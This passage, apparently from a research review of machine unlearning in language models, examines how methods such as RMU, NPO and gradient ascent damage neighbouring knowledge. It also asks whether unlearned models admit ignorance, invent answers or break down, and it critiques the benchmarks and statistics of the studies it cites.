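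| Rank | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10 to 50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50 to 100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100 to 250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250 to 500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Over 500 | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

Let *U*(*θ*, *c*) be the share of questions about article *c* that a model with weights *θ* answers correctly. With *θ* for the original model and *θ*′ for the unlearned one, the loss on that article is

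$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)$$

If the original model gets four of the five rhinovirus questions right and the unlearned model gets three, the loss is 0.2. The ripple-effect function averages these losses over the set *K*ₓ of all articles at distance *x*:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{|K_x|}\sum_{c \in K_x} \Delta(c)$$

Rank is a rough measure of distance. Wikipedia has so many articles on influenza that one at rank 400 may still be closely related, whereas the list for the Hadza people of Tanzania may include unrelated articles by rank 50. Words with several meanings also distort the ranking. The nearest articles to Agent Orange, the herbicide, include an album, a food dye and the colour orange. People did no better than chance when Rinberg and colleagues asked them whether topics at ranks 100 to 250 or at ranks 500 to 1,000 were closer to a seed. Small differences in the far part of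 a curve therefore mean little.

The benchmark also counts an article once for each list it appears in. With 584 seeds and 200 ranks each, the lists have about 117,000 positions for 70,706 articles, so many articles count at more than one distance. An article on smallpox vaccines could be at rank 6 for one seed and rank 700 for another. Since the developer unlearned all the seeds together, any damage to the model's knowledge of that article would appear at both distances, which probably makes the damage look more widespread than it is.

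### Accuracy near and far from hazardous biology

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight publicly released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different unlearning method. One used RMU, and another combined RMU with adversarial attacks on the model's activations during training. GradDiff uses gradient ascent with a retain term. TAR trains a model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, and ELM trains it to imitate a model without knowledge of the subject. RR redirects the activations associated with the target, RepNoise randomises them, and PB&J projects them away.

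The original model's accuracy was high at every distance. All eight unlearned models lost the most accuracy near the seeds. The loss generally shrank with distance, but some remained beyond rank 50. GradDiff and TAR reduced accuracy at rank 1 by more than 25% relative to the original model, and their accuracy stayed low at every distance. Their loss at ranks over 500, where many articles have nothing to do with biology, looks more like general damage than a ripple effect. RR and PB&J lost less accuracy near the seeds and almost none far from them.

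The researchers did not match the models for how much they had forgotten, which limits the comparison between methods. Methods that suppressed more knowledge at rank 1 also tended to lose more at ranks 50 and 500. Some of the difference between TAR and RR may therefore reflect how hard the developers trained the models rather than how precise each method is. The comparison also depends on when training stops, because RMU's accuracy fell steadily over eight training checkpoints, while ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered.

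The results do not seem to depend on one model. Rinberg and colleagues ran ELM on four model families and RMU on two, and each method's curves were nearly identical across models. Some of that similarity comes from the questions. The curves for different methods also rise and fall at the same ranks, which the researchers attribute to some questions being harder than others. The loss relative to the original model is therefore a better guide to the damage than the shape of any one curve.

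### Why the nearest neighbours lose so little

Accuracy on the original WMDP questions fell much further than accuracy on the closest articles, those at rank 1. This is surprising if damage spreads through shared representations, because accuracy on the closest articles should then fall almost as much. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that current methods suppress particular surface forms rather than the underlying concepts. They also blame words with several meanings, which put irrelevant articles near a seed. But they found counterintuitive matches in fewer than 1% of the cases they reviewed by hand, which seems too few to explain a large gap.

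Another possibility is that the methods worked as intended. The average at rank 1 combines hazardous and harmless articles. For example, the closest article to "2001 anthrax attacks" is "Anthrax weaponization", which a developer would want the model to forget, while the closest article to "Horizontal gene transfer" is "Homologous recombination", which is ordinary genetics. High accuracy on hazardous articles would mean that the removal was superficial, but high accuracy on harmless ones would mean that it was precise. Separate curves for the two kinds would help to distinguish these explanations.

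The answer key may also hide some of the damage. The right answer is C for 44% of the questions and B for 38%, so a model that knew nothing and always chose C would score 44% rather than 25%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the measured drop in score, because both models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change a model's preference for certain letters. The benchmark will understate the damage if an unlearned model drifts toward C, and overstate it if the model drifts toward A.

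None of these curves measures invention, because all the questions are multiple-choice. The definition of *U* allows other measures, and Rinberg and colleagues mention calibration, but their experiments used only accuracy. Plotting calibration error against distance would show whether a model's confidence falls along with its knowledge. If accuracy on rhinoviruses fell by 20 points and confidence by only 2, users would have little warning of the extra errors.

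### Similar meaning or similar wording

Two questions can be close in wording without being close in meaning. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" has little to do with J. K. Rowling, but it has the same form as "When was J. K. Rowling born?" Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested which kind of closeness does more to predict damage. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget the answers to 150 questions about ten famous people, and then tested three groups of questions that it should still have been able to answer:

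- questions about people in the same profession as a target;
- questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to a target's page and back;
- questions about other subjects, worded like those in the forget set.

The researchers compared wording by replacing names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counting the edits needed to turn one question into another. Questions in the last group had to be at least 75% similar to forget-set questions with the same pattern. Those in the other two groups could be at most 40% similar, so the experiment largely separates wording from meaning.

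Chang and Lee adjusted the training so that every method caused roughly the same amount of forgetting. They scored the replies from 0 to 1 by averaging four measures, including word overlap with the right answer and the probability the model gave to that answer. They repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors. The table shows the share of the original score that each group lost, calculated from their results. Their "preference for 'I don't know'" method trains the model to prefer replies that admit ignorance over the right answer.

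| Method | Real people: same profession | Real people: linked pages | Real people: similar wording | TOFU: same field | TOFU: similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43% | 42% | 51% | 42% | 35% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% | 61% | 61% |
| Refusal tuning | 74% | 72% | 77% | 71% | 64% |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 70% | 76% | 82% | 55% | 42% |

For real people, the questions with similar wording lost the most under every method. Chang and Lee write that TOFU shows the same pattern, but in their figures the two groups tied under NPO, and the similarly worded questions lost less under the other three methods. Each TOFU group had only 34 questions, so the difference may be noise, but the results still don't support the claim.

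The result for real people also weakened when GPT-4o rephrased the questions. After gradient ascent, the model scored about the same on rephrased versions of the similarly worded questions (0.310) and the differently worded ones (0.313). The first group had still lost more, but only because it started higher, at 0.702 against 0.617. This suggests that at least part of the extra damage depends on the exact form of the question.

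Chang and Lee offer another argument that wording matters more than meaning, but the evidence for it is weak. All the targets were people, so if meaning mattered most, scores should have fallen more on similarly worded questions about people than on those about companies or products. They report that gradient ascent lowered scores by 51% on questions about people and by 84% on those about companies. However, the paper lists the same scores, to three decimal places, for gradient ascent and NPO in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error.

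Measurements inside the models give better support. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studied how forgotten facts come back when someone trains an unlearned model on new text. Suppose the model should forget that a fictitious person, Ainsley Veyra, worked for a certain company. A sentence of the same form about another person's employer was much closer to the target in the model's activations and gradients than a sentence about where Veyra lives. Training that changes how the model handles one sentence should therefore also affect others of the same form.

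How much wording matters probably depends on the forget set. If the set consists of hundreds of short questions, many starting with "When was" or "Which book", the model can easily learn their form as a cue. The WMDP biology corpus consists of research papers, which vary much more in form. Chang and Lee did not test hazardous knowledge, and RippleBench did not vary wording independently of meaning, so neither study shows whether wording or meaning matters more for the WMDP biology corpus.

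A developer can avoid choosing between the two by measuring distance in the model's activations, which reflect both. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured distance this way and found that the closer a retained example was to the forget set, the more the model's answer changed after unlearning. That fits the calculation in the previous section, where a neighbour moved in proportion to its similarity to the target. The paper measured change with ROUGE-L, which compares the sequences of words in the old and new answers. A false answer, a refusal or a harmless rewording can each lower the score.

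In Chang and Lee's experiment, both methods that train the model to say "I don't know" lowered scores on questions about real people more than gradient ascent or NPO did. Needless refusals are a likely reason, but the experiment can't confirm this, because "I don't know" and a false date of birth both reduce the score.

### Harmless questions that fail

Open-ended questions let a model fail in more ways. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used them to look for "knowledge holes", which are clear, harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the information needed to answer them.

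The researchers first tested knowledge near the target. A language model picked key terms from each forget-set text and wrote a harmless question about each term. For example, instructions for a pipe bomb might lead to a question about how plumbers use pipes. For RMU, the researchers generated 1,000 of these questions from 200 texts in the WMDP biology corpus. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that the forget-set texts could help answer, which left 105. For three other methods, the researchers started with 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drugs and weapons and ended with 161 questions.

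GPT-4o mini also graded the replies from 1 to 10. The table compares these grades with scores on MMLU and MT-Bench, a general conversation test also graded out of 10. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training the model to give irrelevant replies to the target prompts.

| Method | Adjacent questions, before → after | Replies with the lowest grade | MMLU, before → after | MT-Bench, before → after |
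|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 0.585 → 0.574 | 7.26 → 6.96 |
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 0.535 → 0.512 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 0.535 → 0.516 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPO with a retain term | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 0.535 → 0.536 | 6.70 → 6.04 |

RMU was tested on a different model and forget set from the other methods, so its figures aren't comparable with theirs. With RMU, a developer who looked only at MMLU would see a loss of about one percentage point, even though nearly half the model's replies to harmless questions near the target were useless. The damage from the other methods was easier to notice, because they lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

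*RA²* (2026), a paper on protecting knowledge close to the forget set, gives another example of how MMLU can miss changes in that knowledge. Its method trains on ordinary WikiText passages. When it used 100 different passages instead of 500, one score for adjacent knowledge rose from 41.77% to 52.04%, while MMLU fell only from 56.56% to 55.90%.

The last part of training can do most of the damage. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model still gave harmful help on 4% of the target prompts, and its average grade on adjacent questions was 7.01, close to the original 7.26. By step 740 it gave no harmful help, but the grade had fallen to 3.45. In a separate experiment, Ko and colleagues retrained with LLMU three times, adjusting all the weights instead of a small added set. The average grade on adjacent questions was 5.24, with a standard deviation of about 2, so the damage can vary widely between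 runs of the same method.

These questions may exaggerate how much nearby knowledge is lost, because each one comes from a key term in the forget set. Dang and colleagues found that such terms can disrupt an unlearned model even when they are irrelevant to the question. A model that still knows about plumbing might answer a plumbing question incorrectly because it contains the word "pipe". Asking for the same information without the key term would distinguish lost knowledge from this disruption, though a user who naturally writes the word gets an equally bad answer in both cases.

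### Prompts selected because they fail

Ko and colleagues also searched for failures further from the target, which they call latent knowledge holes. They used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. It earned the highest reward, 10, when a valid question produced gibberish, and smaller rewards for better replies. The researchers kept only questions that had earned a 10, then removed invalid questions, near-duplicates and ones that overlapped with the forget set. For RMU, 75 questions remained, and the unlearned model's replies to 74 of them (98.7%) got the lowest grade.

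All 75 questions were chosen because the unlearned model had already failed them, so that figure does not estimate how often users would see failures. The search shows that such questions exist, but not how common they are. The original model's average grade of 7.75 on them shows that they were answerable. At step 600 of LLMU, when only 0.6% of replies to adjacent questions got the lowest grade, the same search still found a set of latent questions on which the model averaged 1.27. A determined search can apparently find many failures even in a model that seems nearly intact. Running the same search on the original model would show how many of these failures unlearning had caused.

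The topics of the latent questions are more informative than the failure rate. For RMU, nearly all of them concerned viruses, vaccines, diagnostics and related research, while for the other three methods they also covered food, folklore, history and entertainment. This suggests that RMU's damage is more concentrated around its target, which fits its small losses on general exams. The evidence is limited because the search started from questions near the forget set and may have stayed there once it found an easy source of failures. Training a model on the failed questions restored some of the answers, but the search then found new questions that the model failed.

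### Breakdown or invention

Most of the lowest-graded replies could not mislead anyone. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the model unlearned by gradient ascent repeated the word "here". The NPO model began a sensible definition of a lethal dose and then got stuck repeating "1. a". The RMU model answered a question about influenza surveillance with disconnected words. LLMU's replies were often fluent but irrelevant. When asked how to dispose of dangerous chemicals, the LLMU model falsely wrote that the word "India" did not exist until 1836, which nobody would take for an answer to the question.

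The detailed grades are consistent with this finding. Ko and colleagues also had the replies scored from 1 to 5 on qualities including accuracy and fluency. A model that had started to confabulate should lose accuracy but stay fluent. On adjacent questions, RMU's accuracy and fluency fell together, from 4.85 to 2.96 and from 4.83 to 2.89. Only LLMU stayed noticeably more fluent (3.08) than accurate (2.45), as one would expect from training on irrelevant but well-formed replies.

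RMU tended to either ruin a reply or leave it nearly as good as before. If 48 of the 105 replies got a grade of 1 and the overall average was 4.50, the other 57 must have averaged about 7.4, not far below the original 7.85. The same calculation gives about 5 for LLMU and NPO, so their remaining replies were often mediocre. Some of those could be confabulations, but others were probably sensible answers that broke down halfway, like the definition of a lethal dose.

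Some of the 57 replies that seemed undamaged by RMU may still contain confident falsehoods, despite their good grades. The grader, GPT-4o mini, had instructions to consider accuracy but no reference answer, so it had to rely on its own knowledge. It would easily recognise gibberish, but it could miss a wrong date or dosage in a well-written paragraph.

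## What does an unlearned model say about the topic it lost?

When someone asks an unlearned model about the target itself, the best reply is usually to admit that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues measured how often models do this, testing nine unlearning methods on the chat model Zephyr-7B with WMDP's hazardous biology as the target. One method was refusal tuning. Three others (RMU, its extension BLUR, and maximum-entropy unlearning) scramble the model's internal state or its output. The other five were NPO, GradDiff and variants of the two.

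### Admissions of ignorance

The researchers put about 1,200 open-ended questions to each model, with and without an instruction to refuse if it was unsure. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I don't know" or "unable to answer". Whenever a model declined, the researchers asked whether it was really sure it didn't know. They counted the admission as stable if the model answered yes or declined again.

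The table gives the results for the scrambling methods, along with three tests of what the model should have kept. The last column shows how many general-knowledge questions the model answered correctly.

| Zephyr-7B | Admits ignorance | Still does after the follow-up | MMLU | Follows instructions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 58.5 | 99.0% | 1,591 |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 57.5 | 98.4% | 1,597 |
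| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 57.7 | 98.4% | 1,560 |
| Maximum entropy | 3.58% | 3.10% | 54.0 | 98.4% | 1,496 |

RMU removed most of the knowledge, but the model still almost never said that it didn't know. The drop from 1.85% to 1.36% means little, because 1.36% is only about 16 replies. When Gu and colleagues checked their program against GPT-4.1-mini on 4,000 replies, the program wrongly flagged 2.3% of the non-refusals as refusals, so every apparent admission by the RMU model could be a false alarm. The fall to 0.19% after the follow-up question is based on the same few replies.

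The original model's figure is just as revealing. Zephyr answered 64.7% of the multiple-choice versions correctly before unlearning. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 53% of the answers:

$$\frac{0.647 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.53$$

Before unlearning, Zephyr therefore lacked the answer to about 47% of the questions, but it admitted ignorance on at most 4% of those. If unlearning had removed all the knowledge and left this tendency unchanged, the model would have admitted ignorance on about 4% of all the questions. The actual rate was close to that after maximum-entropy unlearning, higher after BLUR and lower after RMU. The scrambling methods therefore mostly increased the number of questions Zephyr couldn't answer, and it rarely admitted ignorance even before unlearning.

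A low rate of admissions does not show whether the other replies were inventions, correct answers or gibberish. Gu and colleagues describe RMU's replies as often hallucinated, but the RMU model that Ko and colleagues tested produced disconnected words on at least one nearby topic.

RMU barely changed the retained scores. It also had little effect on the scores from two further tests, which Gu and colleagues treat as measures of honesty. The model endorsed its own answers to common-sense questions 89.6% of the time, up from 87.9%. Its score for resisting misleading examples, in which the right answer was always option A, fell from 53.4 to 51.6. None of these tests covers ordinary virology or other neighbouring domains, so they can't detect the damage described in the previous section.

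Gradient ascent did much more harm to general ability. The NPO and GradDiff models scored 43.7 and 42.6 on MMLU, followed none of the test instructions, and answered only 53 general-knowledge questions correctly. Two variants of these methods also scored exactly 53, which looks more like a quirk of the scoring than 53 facts that all four models kept. SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't use a frozen copy of the original model, did less damage and still answered 1,332 of these questions correctly.

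### Choosing "I don't know" for its position

The models trained by gradient ascent looked more honest on multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The clearest figures come from a second model with 8 billion parameters, which the paper calls Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another. The original version chose "I don't know" for 12.1% of the questions, and the NPO version chose it for 71.0%.

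Gu and colleagues then replaced the text of the fifth option with "I like the weather in California". A model that chose the option for its meaning should have stopped choosing it. The rate fell to 2.4% for the original version, but the NPO version chose the weather sentence 71.1% of the time.

They also shuffled the positions of the options for the Zephyr models. Choosing at random among five options would give 20%.

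| Zephyr-7B, shuffled options | Chooses "I don't know" | Chooses the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| SimNPO | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| GradDiff | 19.7% | 17.9% |

Only the original model clearly distinguished the two. The gradient-ascent models showed gaps of one or two points, which chance alone could produce with about 1,200 questions. The RMU model's choices were also close to random, and they depended heavily on the format. When the format changed, for example to lower-case letters or Greek names for the options, its rate of choosing "I don't know" had a standard deviation of 12.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the original. A developer who tested only one format could therefore get a very misleading figure.

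### Leaked, invented, declined or broken

Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, directly counted invented answers from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They took a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fine-tuned on biographies of fictitious authors and made it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of those authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each answer with the true one and classified it as revealing the forgotten fact, inventing a different one, declining to answer, or incoherent.

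The largest forget set had 400 questions. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. The last column shows the conditional confabulation rate, which is the share of invented answers among those that did not reveal the fact. The KL method is gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model. R²MU adapts RMU to reasoning models by also pushing the activations for their written reasoning toward random vectors.

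| Method | Revealed the fact | Invented | Declined | Incoherent | Conditional confabulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 324 | 72 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| GradDiff | 359 | 39 | 0 | 2 | 95% |
| KL | 308 | 85 | 3 | 4 | 92% |
| Refusal tuning | 334 | 26 | 28 | 12 | 39% |
| R²MU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 397 | 0.3% |

When the first three methods suppressed a fact, the model nearly always invented another, at similar rates of 94% to 96% on the 5% forget set. But these methods suppressed few facts, so invented answers were only 10% to 21% of all the answers in the table. In most cases the model still revealed the truth, so the 94% to 96% rates alone would overstate how often it invents answers about the target.

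Refusal tuning, which trained the model on reasoned examples of "I don't know", produced fewer inventions, but the model still declined only 28 times out of 400. R²MU suppressed every fact by breaking the model. When asked which award one author had won, the model wrote long runs of full stops and commas and never answered.

Maccoby and Wang repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, again with the largest forget set. With GradDiff, the model suppressed about half the facts and invented 98.5% of the answers that did not reveal the fact, so about half of all its answers were false. With KL, it suppressed 80.5% of the facts, but of the answers that did not reveal the fact, only 42% were inventions and 47% were incoherent. This weakly supports the earlier prediction that a little gradient ascent produces plausible substitutes and a lot produces breakdown. The support is weak because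 the two models may differ in other ways.

The counts also depend on the judge's rules. A guess introduced by "maybe" counted as an invention, and so did an invented detail followed by gibberish. An answer that mixed true and invented details counted as revealing the fact, so some inventions would go uncounted. The rules were at least easy to apply consistently, since GPT-4o agreed with Claude on 94 of 100 answers. The larger weakness is that Maccoby and Wang give no breakdown for the model before unlearning, so some of the false answers may be mistakes it already made, although it had been trained on these facts.

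A common way to score forgetting would have hidden the difference between gibberish and an honest reply. The benchmark's original score for reasoning partly measures how little the new text resembles the old. On 385 of the 400 questions, R²MU's broken output scored better on this component than a coherent refusal from Maccoby and Wang's method. The refusal repeated part of the question before declining, so it resembled the original reasoning more. Tuning a model to raise this score could therefore make it less honest.

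### Does confidence fall along with knowledge?

A false answer is easier to catch if the model gives it with low confidence. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured confidence in individual facts before and after unlearning in versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 8 and 7 billion parameters. They asked whether a stated fact was true and recorded the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unknown". They summarised the three as an entropy, which is zero when the model is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely:

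$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

One of the facts was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The entropy for this fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127, which means the probability of the model's preferred answer fell from about 96% to at most 72%. Across the paper's five worked examples, average entropy rose from 0.42 to 1.27 for the forgotten facts and from 0.31 to 0.56 for eight related facts.

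This result is encouraging only if it is typical, and the researchers chose these examples to show that a fact can seem forgotten while the model remains confident of related facts from which someone could infer it. Examples chosen for that purpose will show a large rise for the target and a small one for its neighbours. The researchers also had to rescale Llama's probabilities to make them meaningful, which reduced its expected calibration error from 0.475 to 0.031. Those figures are for the original model, and unlearning could change how much correction it needs.

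For heavily damaged models, the evidence suggests the opposite. Gu and colleagues found extreme token preferences after gradient ascent and NPO, which amount to very low entropy. A user who treated high probability as a sign of reliability would therefore trust these models most when they were least reliable.

The amount of training could explain the disagreement. As training suppresses the right answer, the model's confidence falls, then rises again as a wrong answer replaces it. In the earlier worked example, the right answer and the plausible wrong one are almost level after two steps, at 45% and 42%, but three steps later the model is confidently wrong. Wei and colleagues generally kept the last version whose answers on neighbouring facts were at least 80% unchanged, whereas the NPO model that Gu and colleagues tested could no longer follow instructions. The comparison is only suggestive,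 because one study measured entropy over three possible answers and the other over the whole vocabulary.

Unlearning can also lower a model's confidence in facts it should keep. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about fictitious authors, then used gradient ascent to make it forget 100 of them. A second run also targeted 100 facts about the same authors that the model had never learned. After 60 steps, the average probability of the right answers about other authors had fallen from nearly 1 to 0.66 in the first run and 0.41 in the second. The overlap in wording between the model's own answers and the right ones differed much less between the runs, at 0.64 and 0.61.

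The second model was therefore much less sure of the right answers, although its own answers were only slightly worse. Someone who relied on its confidence to judge its answers would reject more good ones. The researchers attribute the extra damage to the added facts. The model had no specific memory of them to weaken, so the training signal overlapped more with what it knew about everyone else. This matters in practice because people who ask for their information to be deleted can't see which details the model learned.

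Unlearning might leave a sign of uncertainty inside the model even if its answers don't express any. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, looked for such a sign with probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's activations the chance that its answer is right. They used mild gradient ascent to make three models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, worse at answering easy science questions. They trained probes on the weakened models, then applied them to the original models on much harder questions. If forgetting resembles ordinary ignorance internally, a probe trained to detect one should also detect the other.

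The probes improved in 10 of 12 comparisons on a score that combines calibration with the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of graduate-level science questions, the calibration error of a probe applied before the model answered fell from 0.728 to 0.546. However, ranking improved in only 4 of the 12 comparisons. Most of the gain could therefore come from probes that give lower confidence on every question, which helps on hard questions without identifying the doubtful answers.

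Another result raises the possibility that the signal reflects disruption in general rather than forgetting. Hager and colleagues also trained probes on models they had disturbed with random noise instead of unlearning. These probes beat the ordinary ones in 11 of the 12 comparisons and were the best of all in 9. In a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained after NPO were worse than ordinary ones. Because the researchers applied all the probes to the original models, their experiments don't show how confident an unlearned model is in its own false answers.

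### Would a model that never learned the facts also invent answers?

Unlearning may not cause these inventions. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats a model fine-tuned only on the data to be kept as the ideal. Such a model could also invent answers, since, as Yoon and colleagues accept, a model can hallucinate about facts it never learned.

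The results for Zephyr support this objection. The original model rarely responded that it didn't know, even to questions it couldn't answer, and RMU left that rate about the same. There is little reason to think that a Zephyr trained without hazardous biology would have given that response more often. Better refusals would have required different chat training, whatever the unlearning method.

The second model in the same study had the opposite result. Before unlearning, it declined 5.9% of the open-ended questions and lacked the answers to about 39%, by the same correction for guessing. It therefore declined up to 15% of the questions it couldn't answer. After GradDiff it knew almost none of the answers, so at the same rate it would have declined about 15% of all the questions, but it declined only 0.2%. The model was damaged but still followed about 90% of the test instructions. Gradient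 ascent seems to have removed its refusals as well as its knowledge.

Some of those lost refusals may not have been admissions of ignorance. The program that counted them also accepted phrases such as "sorry" and "I can't answer", which chat models use to refuse dangerous questions too, as in the experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues. GradDiff may therefore have weakened the model's safety training rather than its ability to recognise what it doesn't know. The replies that replaced those refusals could also have been gibberish.

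A retrained reference model would test the objection more directly. This is practical for fictitious authors, because the researcher only has to repeat the fine-tuning without the authors in the forget set, which gives a model that has never seen their names. If recognising a name makes a model more likely to answer, as the studies of Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest, the retrained model should decline more often than an unlearned model that still recognises the names. If the two invent answers equally often, name recognition probably has little effect.

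The model in the experiment by Kim, Lee and colleagues learned some facts about each author but not others. One could measure how often it invents answers about the missing facts before any unlearning, then how often it invents answers about the facts it was deliberately made to forget. Comparing the two rates within this single model would separate the effect of unlearning from ordinary guessing. But the researchers scored answers by their probability and their overlap with the truth, and neither measure distinguishes an invented answer from "I don't know."

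For hazardous biology, the closest equivalent to retraining is data filtering, in which the developer removes texts about the target before pretraining. This is a harder test of the objection because the remaining data would still include words such as "anthrax" in news and history. A filtered model might therefore recognise the topic but lack the scientific knowledge, and invent answers for the same reason an unlearned model might.

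The order of training could still give the filtered model an advantage. Its gaps already exist when chat training begins, so that training can teach it to decline questions it can't answer. Unlearning usually removes knowledge after chat training, when the model has already learned which topics it can handle. A fair comparison would give both models the same chat training and sort their open-ended answers into right, wrong, abstaining and incoherent. If both invented answers equally often, changing the unlearning method would help little, and developers would need to improve the chat training instead.

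## Does unlearning make a model invent answers on other topics?

Counterfactual tuning trains a model on false answers about the target, which might also teach it to make things up about unrelated topics. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this hallucination spillover in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*. They report large increases in hallucination after counterfactual tuning and much smaller ones after gradient ascent or NPO. Their experiment is the most direct test of the question so far, but their score makes it hard to tell whether the models invented anything.

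### Seven methods and 200 public figures

RWKU is a benchmark in which a model has to forget a real public figure, such as Stephen King, without losing other knowledge. It has 200 targets and tests forgetting with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts. Ye and colleagues added measures of side effects to create RWKU+. They tried seven unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

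Two of the methods use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another. One teaches the model to prefer a refusal to its original description of the person, and the other teaches it to prefer a false passage. Counterfactual tuning trains the model on false passages. AltPO resembles DPO, but trains the model to prefer several alternative answers to each question. The remaining three methods are gradient ascent, NPO and refusal tuning.

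To compare methods that forget by different amounts, Ye and colleagues divide the accuracy lost on retained questions, Δ*r*, by the accuracy lost on questions about the target, Δ*f*:

$$\text{Retain Cost} = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

| Method | Llama: target | Llama: retained | Llama: Retain Cost | Mistral: target | Mistral: retained | Mistral: Retain Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.923 | 0.921 | | 0.799 | 0.825 | |
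| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.263 | 0.584 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.454 | 0.650 | 0.51 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.298 | 0.574 | 0.50 |
| DPO, refusals | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.556 | 0.684 | 0.58 |
| DPO, false passages | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.91 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.651 | 0.590 | 1.60 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.281 | 0.455 | 0.71 |

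The three counterfactual methods had the worst side effects on both models. Plain counterfactual tuning damaged the knowledge Llama should have kept (39 points) more than the target knowledge (30 points).

Ye and colleagues measured hallucination with HaluEval, a benchmark of accurate and hallucinated text. The table gives their "non-hallucination rate", where higher is better.

| Method | Llama | Change | Mistral | Change |
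|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | | 0.819 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | −0.051 | 0.772 | −0.047 |
| NPO | 0.662 | −0.046 | 0.795 | −0.024 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.851 | +0.143 | 0.764 | −0.055 |
| DPO, refusals | 0.918 | +0.210 | 0.715 | −0.104 |
| DPO, false passages | 0.449 | −0.259 | 0.335 | −0.484 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | −0.326 | 0.706 | −0.113 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | −0.254 | 0.566 | −0.253 |

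On Llama, the methods that teach falsehoods lowered the score by 25 to 33 points, while the two refusal methods raised it. The difference between the two groups is less clear on Mistral, where both refusal methods lowered the score. DPO with refusals lowered it by 10.4 points, almost as much as plain counterfactual tuning (11.3 points).

Ye and colleagues also divide the fall in this score by Δ*f* to get a Hallucination Cost, but that ratio can mislead, so the raw scores are safer to compare. On Mistral the ratio is 0.77 for plain counterfactual tuning and 0.43 for DPO with refusals, mostly because counterfactual tuning removed less of the target. Two of the published costs for Llama also don't match the published scores. The paper gives 1.235 for plain counterfactual tuning and 0.499 for DPO with false passages, but recalculating them from the scores gives about 1.09 and 0.47.

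### Answering questions or judging answers

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests whether models can detect hallucinations. The model is given a question and an answer, and outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the answer contains hallucinated content. Two tools for running benchmarks, *aiXamine* (2025) and EvalScope, also use HaluEval in this way. A model can do badly on this task without inventing answers itself.

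Ye and colleagues do not say whether their models judged answers or wrote them. They describe the data as general user queries with ChatGPT's responses and human labels, which matches a part of HaluEval with 5,000 responses, 977 of them labelled as hallucinated. If asked whether each response is hallucinated, a model that always answered "no" would score 80.5%, and one that always answered "yes" would score 19.5%. Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested scored very close to these figures, including Llama 2 (20.46%), Vicuna (19.48%) and an early version of InstructGPT (80.42%).

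Suppose a model can't recognise hallucinations at all and says "yes" to a random share *q* of the responses. Its expected score is

$$R = 0.805 - 0.609\,q$$

The original Llama's score of 0.708 corresponds to saying "yes" 16% of the time, and its score of 0.382 after plain counterfactual tuning corresponds to 69%. A stronger tendency to say "yes" could therefore explain the whole drop. Replies that are neither "yes" nor "no" would also lower the score. Alpaca scored only 9.54% in the original tests, less than it would have scored by always saying "yes", and invalid replies are a likely reason.

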